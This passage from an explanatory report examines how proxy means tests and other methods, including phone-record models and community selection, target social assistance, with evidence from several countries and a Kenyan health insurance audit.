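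People found it harder to learn why they were not receiving the transfer. A street vendor who lived in one room with her daughters had visited the ministry three times without getting a clear answer. She guessed that she had lost the transfer because she had registered her plot of land. Another woman, whose husband was disabled, said officials had told her they were not adding new people to the register. Palacio Ludeña found that poor families often lacked the time and resources to challenge a decision, and that the automated process left no room to reconsider their circumstances.

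Even a family that manages to appeal may be unable to correct the formula's mistake. If officials only check whether they recorded the roof, the fridge and the number of children correctly, a poor family with accurate records will lose its appeal. Families who receive aid by mistake have little reason to complain, so officials learn almost nothing about inclusion errors from appeals.

The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of exclusion, and it can lead an auditor to the wrong district. Suppose a programme wrongly leaves out 400 poor households in one district, where 20% of them appeal, and 800 in a more remote district, where only 5% appeal. The ministry receives 80 appeals from the first district and 40 from the second, although the second has twice as many wrongly excluded households. The share of appeals that succeed doesn't fix this, because it covers only the households that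 managed to appeal.

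## How quickly does a test go out of date?

A correct decision can turn into a mistake after the interview. Suppose that in 2020 an interviewer visited the household of five with a fridge and recorded a score of 7.8, just above the cutoff of 7.7. By 2024 the family has had a baby and sold the fridge. A new interview would give a score of 7.35, low enough to qualify, but the registry still holds the 2020 answers. This is data ageing, the loss of accuracy that occurs as recorded traits go out of date.

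Model ageing is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the link between traits and consumption changes after the analyst fits the score. If fridges became cheap and poor families began to buy them, a weight of 0.30 on fridge ownership would overstate the consumption of families that owned one, even if the registry were up to date.

An update can't correct every error. If the main earner loses a job but the family keeps its fridge, a second interview would produce the same score of 7.8.

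### Measuring ageing with a panel survey

A panel survey, which returns to the same households, can separate these effects. The analyst takes consumption from the latest round as the truth and tries to predict it with every pairing of old and new traits with old and new weights. In this invented example, each figure is the exclusion error in 2024 under a quota rule:

| | Traits recorded in 2020 | Traits recorded in 2024 |
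|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted in 2020 | 48% | 44% |
| Weights fitted in 2024 | 47% | 42% |

A full update would cut the error by six percentage points, from 48% to 42%. If the ministry first interviewed everyone again, the updated traits would remove four points and the new weights another two. If it refitted the weights first, they would remove one point and the updated traits five. Averaged over the two orders, data ageing accounts for 4.5 points and model ageing for 1.5. The analyst should test the 2024 weights out of sample, because an in-sample test would exaggerate model ageing.

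The table doesn't show the test's error when it was new. If the error was 40% in 2020, it has since risen by eight points, and an update would remove only six of them. The other two come from changes that the traits don't capture, such as a wave of job losses.

### Errors rise by nearly two points a year

*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) measured how proxy means tests lose accuracy as they age, using national surveys from four African countries over ten years. An up-to-date test had average inclusion and exclusion errors of 42.4%, and the errors rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. A second abstract of the study, which covers six low- and middle-income countries, gives a rise of roughly 1.5 to 1.9 points a year.

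Programmes typically update their tests only every five to eight years. The next table applies the 1.7-point rise to different schedules, assuming errors grow steadily and each update renews both the traits and the weights.

| Years between updates | Error just before an update | Average error over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 45% |
| 5 | 51% | 47% |
| 8 | 56% | 49% |

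Updating the test every three years instead of every eight would lower the average error by about four percentage points. Updating it every year instead of every three would lower the error by less than two more points and triple the number of interviews. Even constant updating would leave the error at 42%, so most of the mistakes in an old test were there when it was new.

Data ageing accounted for about 1.3 of the 1.7-point rise, roughly three times as much as model ageing. It is also harder for ministries to fix, because updating households' traits means going back to everyone in the registry, while updating the weights takes a survey of only a few thousand households. Aiken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most programmes should update both every one to three years, under what they consider reasonable assumptions about the cost of surveys and of misdirected benefits. Aiken's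 website lists the full study as a working paper. The published abstracts don't give the cost assumptions or results for individual countries, so a ministry can't use them to check whether the advice suits its budget.

New weights may need even less data if analysts build on the old ones. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) tested this with data from Burkina Faso, using a method that fits the weights to communities' rankings of households instead of to consumption. A 2009 model that started from the 2007 estimates did about as well with the smallest sample tested as a model starting from scratch did with the largest. Building on old weights saves money on refitting but does not update old answers in the registry.

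### Burkina Faso: a lead that disappeared

A test can be quite old before anyone receives a payment. In the programmes reviewed in *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020; journal version 2023), benefits started six months to two years after selection, and some then continued for up to two years.

Hillebrecht and colleagues followed households in Nouna, in north-western Burkina Faso, from 2007 to 2009. In 2007, each community chose its poorest 30% of households to receive half-price health insurance. Residents elected three informants, who separately sorted cards representing the households and then settled their differences together. Hillebrecht and colleagues compared these choices with a hypothetical proxy means test that used 15 traits and selected the same number of households. The discount was worth only about 1% of a person's yearly consumption,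 so it probably didn't change who was poor.

They published the share of all households that each method misclassified. The table converts their results into exclusion errors, counting the 30% of households with the lowest consumption in each year as poor. It also shows how a perfect list of the 2007 poor would have performed later, based on how many households moved into and out of that group.

| Time since selection | Proxy means test | Community selection | Perfect list from 2007 | Lottery |
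|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 60% | 0% | 69% |
| 12 months | 58% | 52% | 53% | 69% |
| 30 months | 62% | 64% | 58% | 69% |

The test was eight points ahead at first, six points behind a year later, and roughly level after 30 months. Even with perfect knowledge of consumption in 2007, a program would have missed 53% of the poor in 2008, because they had not been poor the year before. Some of this movement into poverty is real, and some reflects errors in measuring consumption.

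The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks in the table. Neither the test's lead in 2007 nor the communities' lead in 2008 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the swing between the two years is. When measured against a fixed poverty line instead of the poorest 30%, the methods did almost equally well after both 12 and 30 months. The 2009 interviews also took place in a different season from the earlier ones.

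The formula also had an unfair advantage in 2007, because it was tested on the same data used to fit it. Its R² was only 0.10 in villages and 0.20 in town, and in samples of those sizes, 15 traits unrelated to consumption would have produced an R² of about 0.03 and 0.05 by chance. This probably explains part of the formula's early lead and part of its later decline.

Communities may still have known things that the formula did not capture. Their choices reflected movable property that the test left out, especially carts and ploughs in villages and televisions in town. In town, households the community had selected were about 20 percentage points more likely to be among the poorest 30% in 2009 than unselected households with the same recorded traits. Hillebrecht and colleagues suggest that neighbours knew more about a family's health, social ties and past changes in fortune. In villages, the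 same link was positive in 2008 but slightly negative in 2009, when neither method did much better there than a lottery.

They conclude that a proxy means test in Nouna would need repeating almost every year, while community selection would need repeating every two years in villages and every three in town. They also propose fitting formulas to consumption measured a year or more after the household traits, so that the weights predict consumption when benefits arrive. Their sample was too small to show whether these weights would differ from ordinary ones.

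Another option is to predict who will stay poor. *Poverty prediction and targeting over time and space* (Hossain, Jäckering and colleagues, 2025) used a Nigerian panel from 2011 to 2019 to study temporary and persistent poverty. It reports correct predictions in 80% of cases, which is hard to judge without knowing how common each kind of poverty was.

### Colombia in the 2020 crisis

The Colombian evidence seems to contradict the case for frequent updates. For the Inter-American Development Bank study *Shooting a Moving Target*, Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 4,049 families from the Sisbén registry by phone about their income, jobs and possessions in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They fitted a formula to 2019 income per person in half of the families, then used it to choose recipients in the other half for a hypothetical transfer meant for everyone below the extreme poverty line.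 They repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

During the pandemic in 2020, the share of families whose main earner lost a job involuntarily rose to 55%, from 31% in 2019. Job disruptions cut income per person by about 37%. (The study reports 46% to 47%, but its estimate of −0.468 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to 37%.) The test was not updated, and its exclusion error rose from 30% to 35%.

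Beuermann and colleagues compared the unchanged test with three alternatives with the same total budget. The first updated the records of families that had sold possessions. The second raised the cutoff to 1.3 times the extreme poverty line. The third, which they call dynamic, adjusted each family's predicted income when its main earner lost or found a job. The table shows the results for 2020. The study defines inclusion error as the share of non-poor families that a method selects, so the figures here are converted to the share of selected families that are not poor.

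| Method | Coverage | Exclusion error | Inclusion error | Exclusion error of a lottery | Monthly transfer (international dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged test | 47% | 35% | 31% | 53% | 13.5 |
| Records updated for sold possessions | 47% | 35% | 31% | 53% | 13.5 |
| Higher cutoff | 64% | 19% | 37% | 36% | 9.8 |
| Job losses and gains added | 51% | 31% | 32% | 49% | 12.5 |

The updates made no difference because only 2.7% of families sold any of the listed possessions in 2020. Beuermann and colleagues suspect that buyers were hard to find in a slump.

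They also scored the methods on a measure of social welfare that counts extra money as more valuable the poorer its recipient is. With their main weighting, welfare in 2020 was 24% higher with the higher cutoff than with the unchanged test, and 12% higher with the data on jobs. Updating the data on possessions did not raise welfare. With much less weight on the poorest, the higher cutoff raised welfare by less than 1% and the data on jobs raised it by 4%. The higher cutoff spreads the budget over more families, which is most useful to a government that gives priority to people with almost no income.

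Much of the dynamic test's lower exclusion error came from selecting more families. The unchanged test's results at its two cutoffs suggest that raising coverage from 47% to 51% would alone account for about three of the four points. When Beuermann and colleagues held coverage fixed, the two tests had nearly the same error rates. The data on jobs still raised welfare in programmes that covered 10% or 30% of families, apparently by directing money to needier families. In 2021, as incomes recovered, the dynamic test missed 33% of poor families and the unchanged test missed 30%.

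If a government refused to cut payments during a crisis and kept the transfer at 13.5 dollars, the higher cutoff would raise the programme's cost by about 36% and welfare by 32%. The dynamic test, which uses data on jobs, would raise cost by 8% and welfare by 13%, a larger gain per extra dollar.

### Why the findings are compatible

Aiken and colleagues studied gradual change over a decade, while Beuermann and colleagues studied a sudden fall in income and a partial recovery within two years. Over eight years, children are born or leave home, and families replace roofs and buy or lose fridges. New interviews record these changes. In one bad year, income can collapse while almost none of these things change.

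The Colombian updates were also very limited, recording lost possessions but not new babies, household members who had left or moves to worse housing. The study therefore doesn't show that re-interviewing families is useless, although its abstract and that of the 2025 journal version both say that updating the data brings no improvement.

With no update to the test, the exclusion error in Colombia was back at 30% in 2021. An increase of 1.7 points a year would have taken it to about 33%, which is within the study's margin of error. Families also described all three years in one interview and may have remembered their incomes as more stable than they were, which would make the test seem to go out of date more slowly than it did.

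Regular interviews can keep a registry up to date when households' circumstances change slowly. But to reach people who have just lost their income, a ministry needs a cutoff that admits more households, or information that changes as quickly as income does.

### A better algorithm cannot see a sudden loss

Any fixed formula, from a list of points to a deep neural network, gives a household the same score as long as the household's traits stay the same, no matter how far its consumption falls.

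Refitting the formula after the crisis helps only in part. The new weights could lower the scores of all households with certain traits, and under a poverty-line rule more of them would qualify. But two neighbours with the same traits would still get the same score, even if only one had lost a job.

Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu (2026), in *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks*, examined the same problem in estimates of national poverty rates. They compared linear regression, random forests (which average many decision trees), gradient boosting and deep learning, training each model on one survey and using it to predict poverty in a later one. They ran the models with the usual traits that change slowly, and again with indicators that respond quickly, such as whether a household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week.

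The World Bank summary *Poverty monitoring in crisis* reports that poverty in Afghanistan rose from 38.3% in 2011/12 to 54.5% in 2016/17. Without the fast-changing indicators, the four models predicted between 34% and 43%. With them, plain linear regression predicted 53.3%. In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5% to 21.9% after the pandemic lockdowns. The models without the indicators predicted a fall, while linear regression with them predicted 21.2%. All four models did well without the indicators in Rwanda between 2005/06 and 2010/11, when living standards and families' traits improved together.

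These results are strong evidence that the missing information mattered more than the choice of algorithm. They are less informative about whether the same questions would work in an eligibility test. Mistakes about individual households can cancel out in a national estimate, but each one affects a family when the score decides eligibility. The indicators must also keep a stable relationship with living standards, and that relationship could break down once families learned that reporting a meal with meat might disqualify them from a transfer.

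Information about jobs has a similar weakness. About 70% of workers in Sisbén had informal jobs in 2019, so payroll records would miss most job losses and the government would have to ask families. Beuermann and colleagues simulated false answers from 8.7% of the people with a reason to lie, and their results hardly changed. They took that figure from a Uruguayan study of single mothers who gave up formal work when they became eligible for a transfer. Lying to an interviewer is easier than giving up a job, so the true share who would lie could be higher.

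### Phone-based predictions in Haiti

Phone records keep a model's data current, because calls and top-ups change from week to week and the operator records them without visiting anyone. However, the model itself can still go out of date.

Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, tested this on 505 Haitians surveyed in 2018 and again by phone in April 2021. They used gradient boosting to predict an index of household possessions from hundreds of measures of phone use over four months, such as how often people called at night and how much credit they bought. Then they applied the 2018 model to the same people's phone use shortly before the follow-up.

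| Phone records used to fit the model | Wealth predicted | Correlation with actual wealth | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 2018 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 2018–19 | 2021 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 2020–21 | 2021 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The old model's correlation with wealth fell by 16% and its R² by 32%. With 505 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.07, so chance could explain part of the fall.

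The model refitted on the newer records did worse than the old one, although the abstract describes the old model as 15% to 30% worse than a refitted one. The comparison may favour the old model, which was trained on the same people's wealth in 2018, while the refitted model had to predict the wealth of people outside its training data. Either way, refitting does not always improve a model, which also matters when an agency has to choose between newly fitted ones.

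The pandemic fell between the two surveys, and Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues can't separate its effects from the model's ordinary ageing. Only 41% of the people in the poorest fifth in 2018 were still there in 2021. Phone habits also changed. The model relied partly on how many phone masts a person's phone used during the day on weekdays, a sign of how much they moved around. In the first period, people in the richest third in 2018 used 2.8 times as many masts as those in the poorest third. Two years later the ratio for the same people was 2.3, though changes in their wealth could explain part of the difference.

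Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues also suspect that WhatsApp played a part, though they haven't yet tested this. When people move their conversations to the app, the operator can see how much data they use but no longer whom they contact or how often. A model refitted on the new records would lack that information.

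## Do machine learning and other methods make fewer errors?

New algorithms often come with new data, such as phone records, so it can be hard to tell which of the two changed a score's accuracy. When researchers keep the survey the same and change only the algorithm, error rates usually change by a few percentage points at most.

### Different algorithms on the same survey

McBride and Nichols made an early case for machine learning in a 2018 journal paper, using data from Bolivia, Malawi and Timor-Leste that USAID, the American aid agency, had gathered for its own poverty scorecards. Abt Associates' *Retooling Poverty Targeting Using Out-of-Sample Validation and Machine Learning* (2017), a summary from Nichols's employer, says that choosing formulas by their errors on held-out households can substantially improve them. *Machine Learning Models That Are Commonly Used*, a section of the World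 Bank book by Grosh and colleagues, reports that machine learning beat ordinary regression on one measure of accuracy but did worse on another.

In a much larger test summarised in the same section, Areias and Wai-Poi (2022) ran 19 algorithms on household surveys from 17 African countries. Most of the differences in performance were smaller than 5%. If that is a relative difference, an algorithm 5% better than a formula that finds 50% of the poor would find 52.5% of them. One of the two best performers was a traditional regression. In Mongolia, Shrestha compared the existing formula with seven algorithms and found an improvement of about 2%, in only one part of the country.

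Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, found equally small differences in southern Bangladesh. They fitted several formulas to the same 45 household traits and tested each on held-out households, using a quota for the poorest 21%. The exclusion error was 49% with ordinary least squares, 48% with LASSO (a regression that shrinks the weights of less useful traits) and 52% with a random forest.

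The choice of measure can affect which algorithm looks best. Areias and Wai-Poi used several, including the F-score, which combines the two errors into one number:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Precision is 1 minus the inclusion error, and recall is 1 minus the exclusion error. The F-score combines them, with equal weight when β is 1 (F1) and more weight on exclusion when β is 2 (F2). One algorithm, from a family that includes quantile regression, was among the best on both scores under a poverty-line rule and among the worst under a quota. Coverage may explain the reversal, as it did for quantile regression in Brown and colleagues' study.

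### The spatial model in Indonesia

Gonzales Martinez and Cooray report a much larger gain for Indonesia, where exclusion error fell from 28% to 20%. They divided the country into groups of neighbouring districts and fitted a separate model in each. They counted the poorest 40% of households as poor.

| Model | Exclusion error without district groups | Exclusion error with 12 groups | Inclusion error without district groups | Inclusion error with 12 groups |
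|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 28% | 28% | 28% | 32% |
| Gradient boosting | 31% | 29% | 31% | 32% |
| Naive Bayes | 29% | 20% | 44% | 44% |
| Random forest | 57% | 45% | 34% | 29% |

The headline comparison is between linear regression without groups and naive Bayes with groups. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats each trait as a separate piece of evidence about whether a household is poor. It missed fewer poor households, but 44% of those it selected were not poor, compared with 28% for linear regression. Naive Bayes would score higher on F2, by 0.74 to 0.72, while linear regression would score higher on F1, by 0.72 to 0.66.

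These errors imply that naive Bayes selected roughly 57% of households and linear regression roughly 40%, though the estimates are rough because the published errors are averages across areas. If consumption and predictions follow bell curves, a linear regression that also selected 57% would miss only about 13% of the poor. A ministry willing to pay that many households could therefore probably do better by raising the cutoff on its existing formula than by switching to naive Bayes.

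Gonzales Martinez and Cooray also cite a 2025 study of poverty-rate maps by Corral, Henderson and Segovia, which found that machine learning gave more biased estimates than traditional methods, especially in the poorest areas. A biased map could still rank households within an area correctly, but it would mislead a ministry that used it to divide programme places between regions.

### New variables in Costa Rica and Colombia

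The gains in Costa Rica and Colombia were larger, about six and ten percentage points, although the new rules still treated some groups worse than others. *Machine Learning Models That Are Commonly Used* traces the gains to the data and variables used. Noriega-Campero and colleagues pooled several years of surveys, which gave them 22,000 observations in Costa Rica and 462,000 in Colombia, and matched these to official records of income. They calculated new variables from the survey answers, such as the average age and schooling of a household's members, and used a neural network to condense the details of all the members into one more number.

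With the standard variables, gradient boosting made only slightly fewer errors than quantile regression. Quantile regression with the new variables made fewer errors than gradient boosting without them, and achieved more than half of the full improvement. A neural network, which is also a form of machine learning, produced one of the new variables, so the gain from them doesn't come from data alone. But Prosperia, the organisation associated with Noriega-Campero, ranks the choice of algorithm below up-to-date surveys, better variables and calculating new ones.

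Income records would help an ordinary regression too, where they exist.

### Phone records in Togo

Togo had no social registry when the pandemic began. In April 2020 the government launched Novissi, which sent informal workers about $10 every two weeks, at first around the capital, Lomé. People signed up and received the money by phone. The government then wanted to reach poorer people in the countryside.

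Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe their method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. Within these cantons, they predicted each phone subscriber's living standard from records of their phone use, using a model trained on a phone survey of subscribers. The programme had enough money for 29% of people in these cantons.

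The table gives exclusion errors for a quota of 29%, first in the rural programme and then in a simulated national one.

| Selection method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
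| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |

The phone model lowered the exclusion error by 8 to 14 points in the rural programme and by 2 to 5 points in the national simulation, compared with choosing whole areas, the government's main alternative. The advantage was smaller nationally because an area's location predicts poverty better across a whole country than within its poorest cantons. A simple rule that put farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model nationally.

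A model that used many measures of phone use did far better than a ranking by phone spending alone. Machine learning can therefore help more with phone records than with an ordinary survey, whose designers have already picked traits that indicate poverty. Phone records contain hundreds of measures with no obvious weights.

The rural results are less certain than the national ones. The phone survey was too short to measure consumption, so Aiken and colleagues used a proxy means test as the benchmark for poverty. That test explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption, and the phone model was also trained on it. The 53% is the share of people with low proxy scores whom the phone model missed, which may differ from the share of poor people it missed. Most of the model's advantage over choosing whole areas also disappeared when either the model or the phone records were about 18 months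 old.

Poor people without access to a mobile phone could not receive Novissi payments, but the evaluation did not count their exclusion as an error because it covered only people with phones. If one in ten poor people in the rural cantons had no phone, and the model missed 53% of the rest, the true exclusion error would be 58%.

### Phone records in Bangladesh

In 2023 the charity GiveDirectly and the government of Bangladesh used phone records to choose 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a southern district, and gave each about $300. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues compared this method with several others by measuring consumption in about 5,000 households. The phone model used 1,578 measures of phone use from all four networks in the area.

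Each method had to find the poorest 21% of households:

| Selection method | Exclusion error | Share of a lottery's errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 79% | 0% |
| Community meeting | 74% | 6% |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 69% | 13% |
| Phone records | 68% | 14% |
| Ten-question scorecard | 58% | 27% |
| Proxy means test | 48% | 39% |

Phone records identified 32% of the poorest households, and the proxy means test identified 52%. Even the ten-question scorecard, which its designers had fitted to a national survey from 2016–17, identified 42%. These results don't support GiveDirectly's statement that phone selection "matched survey-based methods".

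Households without phones explain little of the gap. They made up 4% of the sample, and on average they were no poorer than the others. Another 2% lacked a phone ranking for other reasons. Aiken and colleagues put both groups at the end of the queue. If the model had ranked them as accurately as the rest, the share of the poor it found would have risen by only about two percentage points.

The proxy means test had some advantages that it might lack in a real programme. Its formula was new and came from a survey of the same area, and the data on traits and consumption came from the same round of interviews. The phone model's task was also harder than in Togo, because living standards vary less within one district than across a country.

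Combining phone records with the survey traits did not generally improve accuracy in Bangladesh, but it did in Afghanistan. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of research on estimating poverty, describes an Afghan test in which phone records did about as well as survey measures and the two combined did better than either alone. That test measured how well each method identified households that qualified for an existing programme for the very poor, so its results may not carry over to tests that judge accuracy against consumption.

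### When is a cheaper method worth using?

A less accurate method can get more money to the poor if it leaves more to hand out. Suppose a programme has $10 for every household it screens, and an interview for a proxy means test costs $4. That leaves $6 to hand out, and at the accuracy found in Bangladesh, 52% of it, or $3.12, reaches the poor. Phone records cost almost nothing per extra household, so the programme can hand out nearly the whole $10, of which 32%, or about $3.20, reaches the poor. With a budget of $20 per household, the proxy means test would get more to the poor, $8.32 compared with about $6.40.

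The two methods deliver the same amount to the poor when

budget per household screened = cost of an interview ÷ (1 − share found by phone ÷ share found by the proxy means test)

Here that is $4 ÷ (1 − 32/52), or about $10.40. The formula leaves out the reference survey, which both methods need.

Aiken and colleagues use a more detailed measure, in which the value of a transfer depends on how poor the recipient is:

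value = [(y + b)^(1−σ) − y^(1−σ)] ÷ (1 − σ)

This measure values a transfer according to how much the household consumed before the programme. The parameter σ (sigma) controls how much more a transfer counts when it goes to a poorer household. With σ set to 3, a transfer of $100 is worth about seven times as much to a household living on $500 a year as to one living on $1,000. The measure also gives some credit for money that goes to households just above the cutoff, which makes the less accurate method look better than it does in the simple formula. If interviews cost $4 each, phone selection does more good in Bangladesh when the budget is below $15 per household screened. With Togo's accuracy, that threshold rises to $51.

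GiveDirectly's programme in Bangladesh had about $50 for each household screened, and an interview cost only $1.25. A proxy means test would have left $229 for each recipient. Selection by phone records would have left $236, but the extra $7 would not have made up for the additional mistakes. The test would have achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect, free selection, compared with 45.1% for phone records and 32.6% for a lottery.

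In Togo, where the programme had only about $24 per household screened, phone selection did slightly better than the proxy means test, at 68.1% to 65.7%. Its real advantage may be larger, because the study gives the cost of an interview in Togo as $4, but its total of $311,650 for screening 207,000 households matches the Bangladeshi cost of $1.25. At $4 per interview, the proxy means test would have left about $69 per recipient instead of the reported $78, while phone selection would have left $82.

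Aiken and colleagues looked at total spending on cash assistance in 95 countries to see how common such tight budgets are. In 66 of them, the budget was above $51 per household, so the proxy means test would do more good at either country's level of accuracy. In ten, it was below $15, which favours phone records. For the other 19, the better method depends on whether phone records would work as well as they did in Togo.

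These comparisons assign the full cost of interviewing to a single programme that pays people once. Many registries serve several programmes for several years, which makes each use of an interview much cheaper. In an emergency, speed may matter more than cost. Togo could not have interviewed the whole country during a lockdown, so it could not have used a proxy means test nationwide, despite the test's lower error rate.

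### Community selection in Indonesia

Neighbours may know things that neither a survey nor a phone company records, such as a recent illness. They may also favour their friends. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tested both possibilities with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. They randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods for choosing who would receive a single payment of about $3:

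- a proxy means test
- a community meeting that ranked every household from richest to poorest
- a combination in which the meeting drew up a shortlist and the proxy means test chose from it

The proxy means test misclassified about 30% of households as above or below a consumption line of $2 per person a day. Each of the other methods misclassified about three percentage points more. If 30% of households were poor and 30% received the money, the exclusion error would be about 50% for the proxy means test and 55% for the other methods, compared with 70% for a lottery. The communities did at least as well as the proxy means test at finding the very poorest.

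Powerful families did not take over the meetings. The organisers invited only local leaders in half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, and the error rate there was the same as where they invited everyone. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to get the payment than other households with similar consumption. But the payment was worth about a day's wage, which may have been too little to tempt them, so the result is weaker evidence about programmes that pay large sums for years.

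Fatigue was a bigger problem. The organisers presented the households in random order, and people at the meetings ranked the first ones more accurately than the proxy means test did. Their accuracy fell as the evening went on. Shorter meetings or smaller groups might therefore reduce errors.

The communities also had a different idea of poverty. They treated widows as poorer than other people with the same consumption, and they gave more weight to how much a household could earn. Their rankings matched people's own sense of how poor they were more closely than the formula's did. Some of the three-point difference is therefore a disagreement about who is poor, which an audit based on consumption would count as error.

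People liked the community method much better. It led to 60% fewer complaints, and villagers suggested fewer changes to the list of recipients. Anger over the lists can disrupt a programme. In 2008, it led more than 2,000 village officials to refuse to take part in the national cash programme. The meetings were also cheaper, at $65 per village compared with $146 for the proxy means test. The gap is smaller if villagers' time is counted, with costs of $110 and $153.

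Community selection did much worse in Bangladesh, where it made only 6% fewer errors than a lottery would. One reason may be that the meetings took place in November 2023, eight months after the March consumption survey, and some households' circumstances would have changed in between. The public setting may also have mattered, since neighbours' private ratings were more accurate than the meetings' decisions.

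Bangladeshi households were still 35 percentage points more likely to call the community meetings fair than the phone-based method. But the organisers had told them almost nothing about how the phone method worked, and households had received very different amounts at different times under the two methods. The survey therefore can't show how people would judge a phone method that had been explained to them.

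Another option is to let people apply and then check whether they qualify. *Targeting the poor*, a report by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues for the evaluation organisation 3ie, describes a trial of this approach in 600 Indonesian villages. The approach reached poorer recipients than a proxy means test did and cost less to run. Community selection again did worse than the proxy means test.

### A formula fitted to neighbours' choices

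Lendie Follett and Heath Henderson, in *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance*, propose using a formula to imitate communities' decisions. A sample of communities rank their households, and an analyst sets the formula's weights on household traits so that the scores match each community's ranking as closely as possible. The agency can then apply the formula elsewhere without holding more community meetings.

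Follett and Henderson tested this on rankings from Hillebrecht and colleagues' Burkina Faso study and the Indonesian experiment. In each country, they fitted the weights to some communities and used them to predict which households other communities would choose.

| | Burkina Faso (20% selected) | Indonesia (30% selected) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid formula's error in predicting communities' choices | 41% | 26% |
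| Proxy means test's error in predicting low consumption | 57% | 30% |
| Lottery | 80% | 70% |

These are the errors with the largest samples. Follett and Henderson conclude that their method beats the proxy means test "on its own terms", but the first two rows measure different things. Neighbours can see a household's roof and animals, so their rankings may be easier to predict from such traits than consumption is. The hybrid formula could reproduce the communities' choices perfectly and still miss many households with low consumption. The result is better evidence that a ministry can copy local judgements cheaply. In Indonesia, the errors stopped falling once the sample reached about 100 communities, or roughly 900 households.

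In both countries, the ordinary formula, fitted to consumption, counted a better roof as a sign of poverty after accounting for other traits, while the communities' version counted it as a sign of wealth. A regression can produce a weight like the first when traits overlap, and that weight may even improve the predictions. But a family would find it much easier to accept losing aid to a neighbour with a worse roof than to one with a better roof.

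The method can also correct for favouritism. The analyst includes a variable for households with links to local leaders when fitting the weights, then ignores it when scoring. In the Indonesian data the estimated favouritism was close to zero, so the correction made little difference.

### Wider coverage or better data?

A ministry with extra money could pay more households or collect more data on households. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues study this choice in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. In their simulations, the ministry improves its predictions by interviewing more people, not by changing the algorithm. An interview costs $13 and a year's transfer costs $100, both adjusted for local prices. Households that aren't interviewed get an average score because the ministry has no data on them.

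They start from a programme that has interviewed 20% of households and pays 5%. Raising coverage by one percentage point reaches many more poor households than interviewing another 1%, but it also costs nearly eight times as much. The budget is well divided when

extra poor households reached by raising coverage ÷ extra poor households reached by more interviews = cost of a transfer ÷ cost of an interview

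For this programme, paying more households and interviewing more households were about equally effective ways to reach the poor. As an invented example, suppose the ministry had $1,300 to spend. It could pay 13 more households. They would be near the cutoff, so perhaps half would be poor, and the programme would reach about six more poor households. Or it could interview 100 new households and keep the number of places the same. If 25 of them scored below the current cutoff, they would replace 25 households near the cutoff. If three quarters of these 25 new households were poor, compared with half of those they replaced, the programme would also reach about six more poor households.

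If the ministry had already interviewed most households, new interviews would find fewer people to add, and the money would do more good as transfers. As the programme covers more people, money can eventually do more good when spent on interviews, because each extra place goes to someone less likely to be poor. In the simulations, a growing programme did best by expanding interviews and transfers together.

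That advice changes when the poorest households count for more. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues repeated the analysis with the measure of value that Aiken and colleagues used in Bangladesh, again with the exponent set to 3. This measure makes a household with almost nothing far more valuable to find than one just below the poverty line. By this measure, the original programme was spending too little on interviews, and a ministry starting from scratch should have put much of its early budget into them.

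With 20% of households interviewed, the ministry could have done more good by paying larger sums to fewer people, but at higher budgets it did better by paying smaller sums to more people.

All of these results compare the full price of an interview with one year of payments. If the answers stayed useful for three years, an interview would cost a little over $4 a year, and the ministry could interview about 23 households, instead of eight, for the price of one annual transfer. That would strengthen the case for collecting data, though less so if families' circumstances changed quickly.

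## What did the audit of Kenya's health insurance score find?

Kenya uses a proxy means test to set health insurance premiums. The Social Health Authority, which has run the country's public health insurance since October 2024, charges households without a salaried job 2.75% of their income. It doesn't know what they earn, so it predicts their income with a formula. A poor family whose living standard is overestimated would get no money from a cash transfer programme, but in Kenya it gets a bill that is too high, and hospitals may turn it away if it doesn't pay.

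In May 2026 two investigative newsrooms, Lighthouse Reports and Africa Uncensored, published an audit of the formula together with The Guardian. They rebuilt it from a government survey and found that it overestimated most of the poorest households and underestimated most of the richest.

### From a questionnaire to a bill

Employers deduct the 2.75% from salaries, but only 17% of Kenya's workers have payslips, according to the investigation in The Elephant. Under the previous scheme, the National Hospital Insurance Fund, informal workers could choose to join for a flat 500 shillings a month. The law that replaced it in 2023 made registration compulsory and tied contributions to income.

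An informal worker now fills in an online form, sometimes with help from a community health volunteer. The questions cover where the household gets its drinking water, what its walls are made of, and whether it owns a radio or a bicycle. The system then returns a premium. The lowest is 300 shillings a month, which is 2.75% of a monthly income of about 10,900 shillings. A household with a smaller income pays a higher percentage even if the formula predicts its income perfectly.

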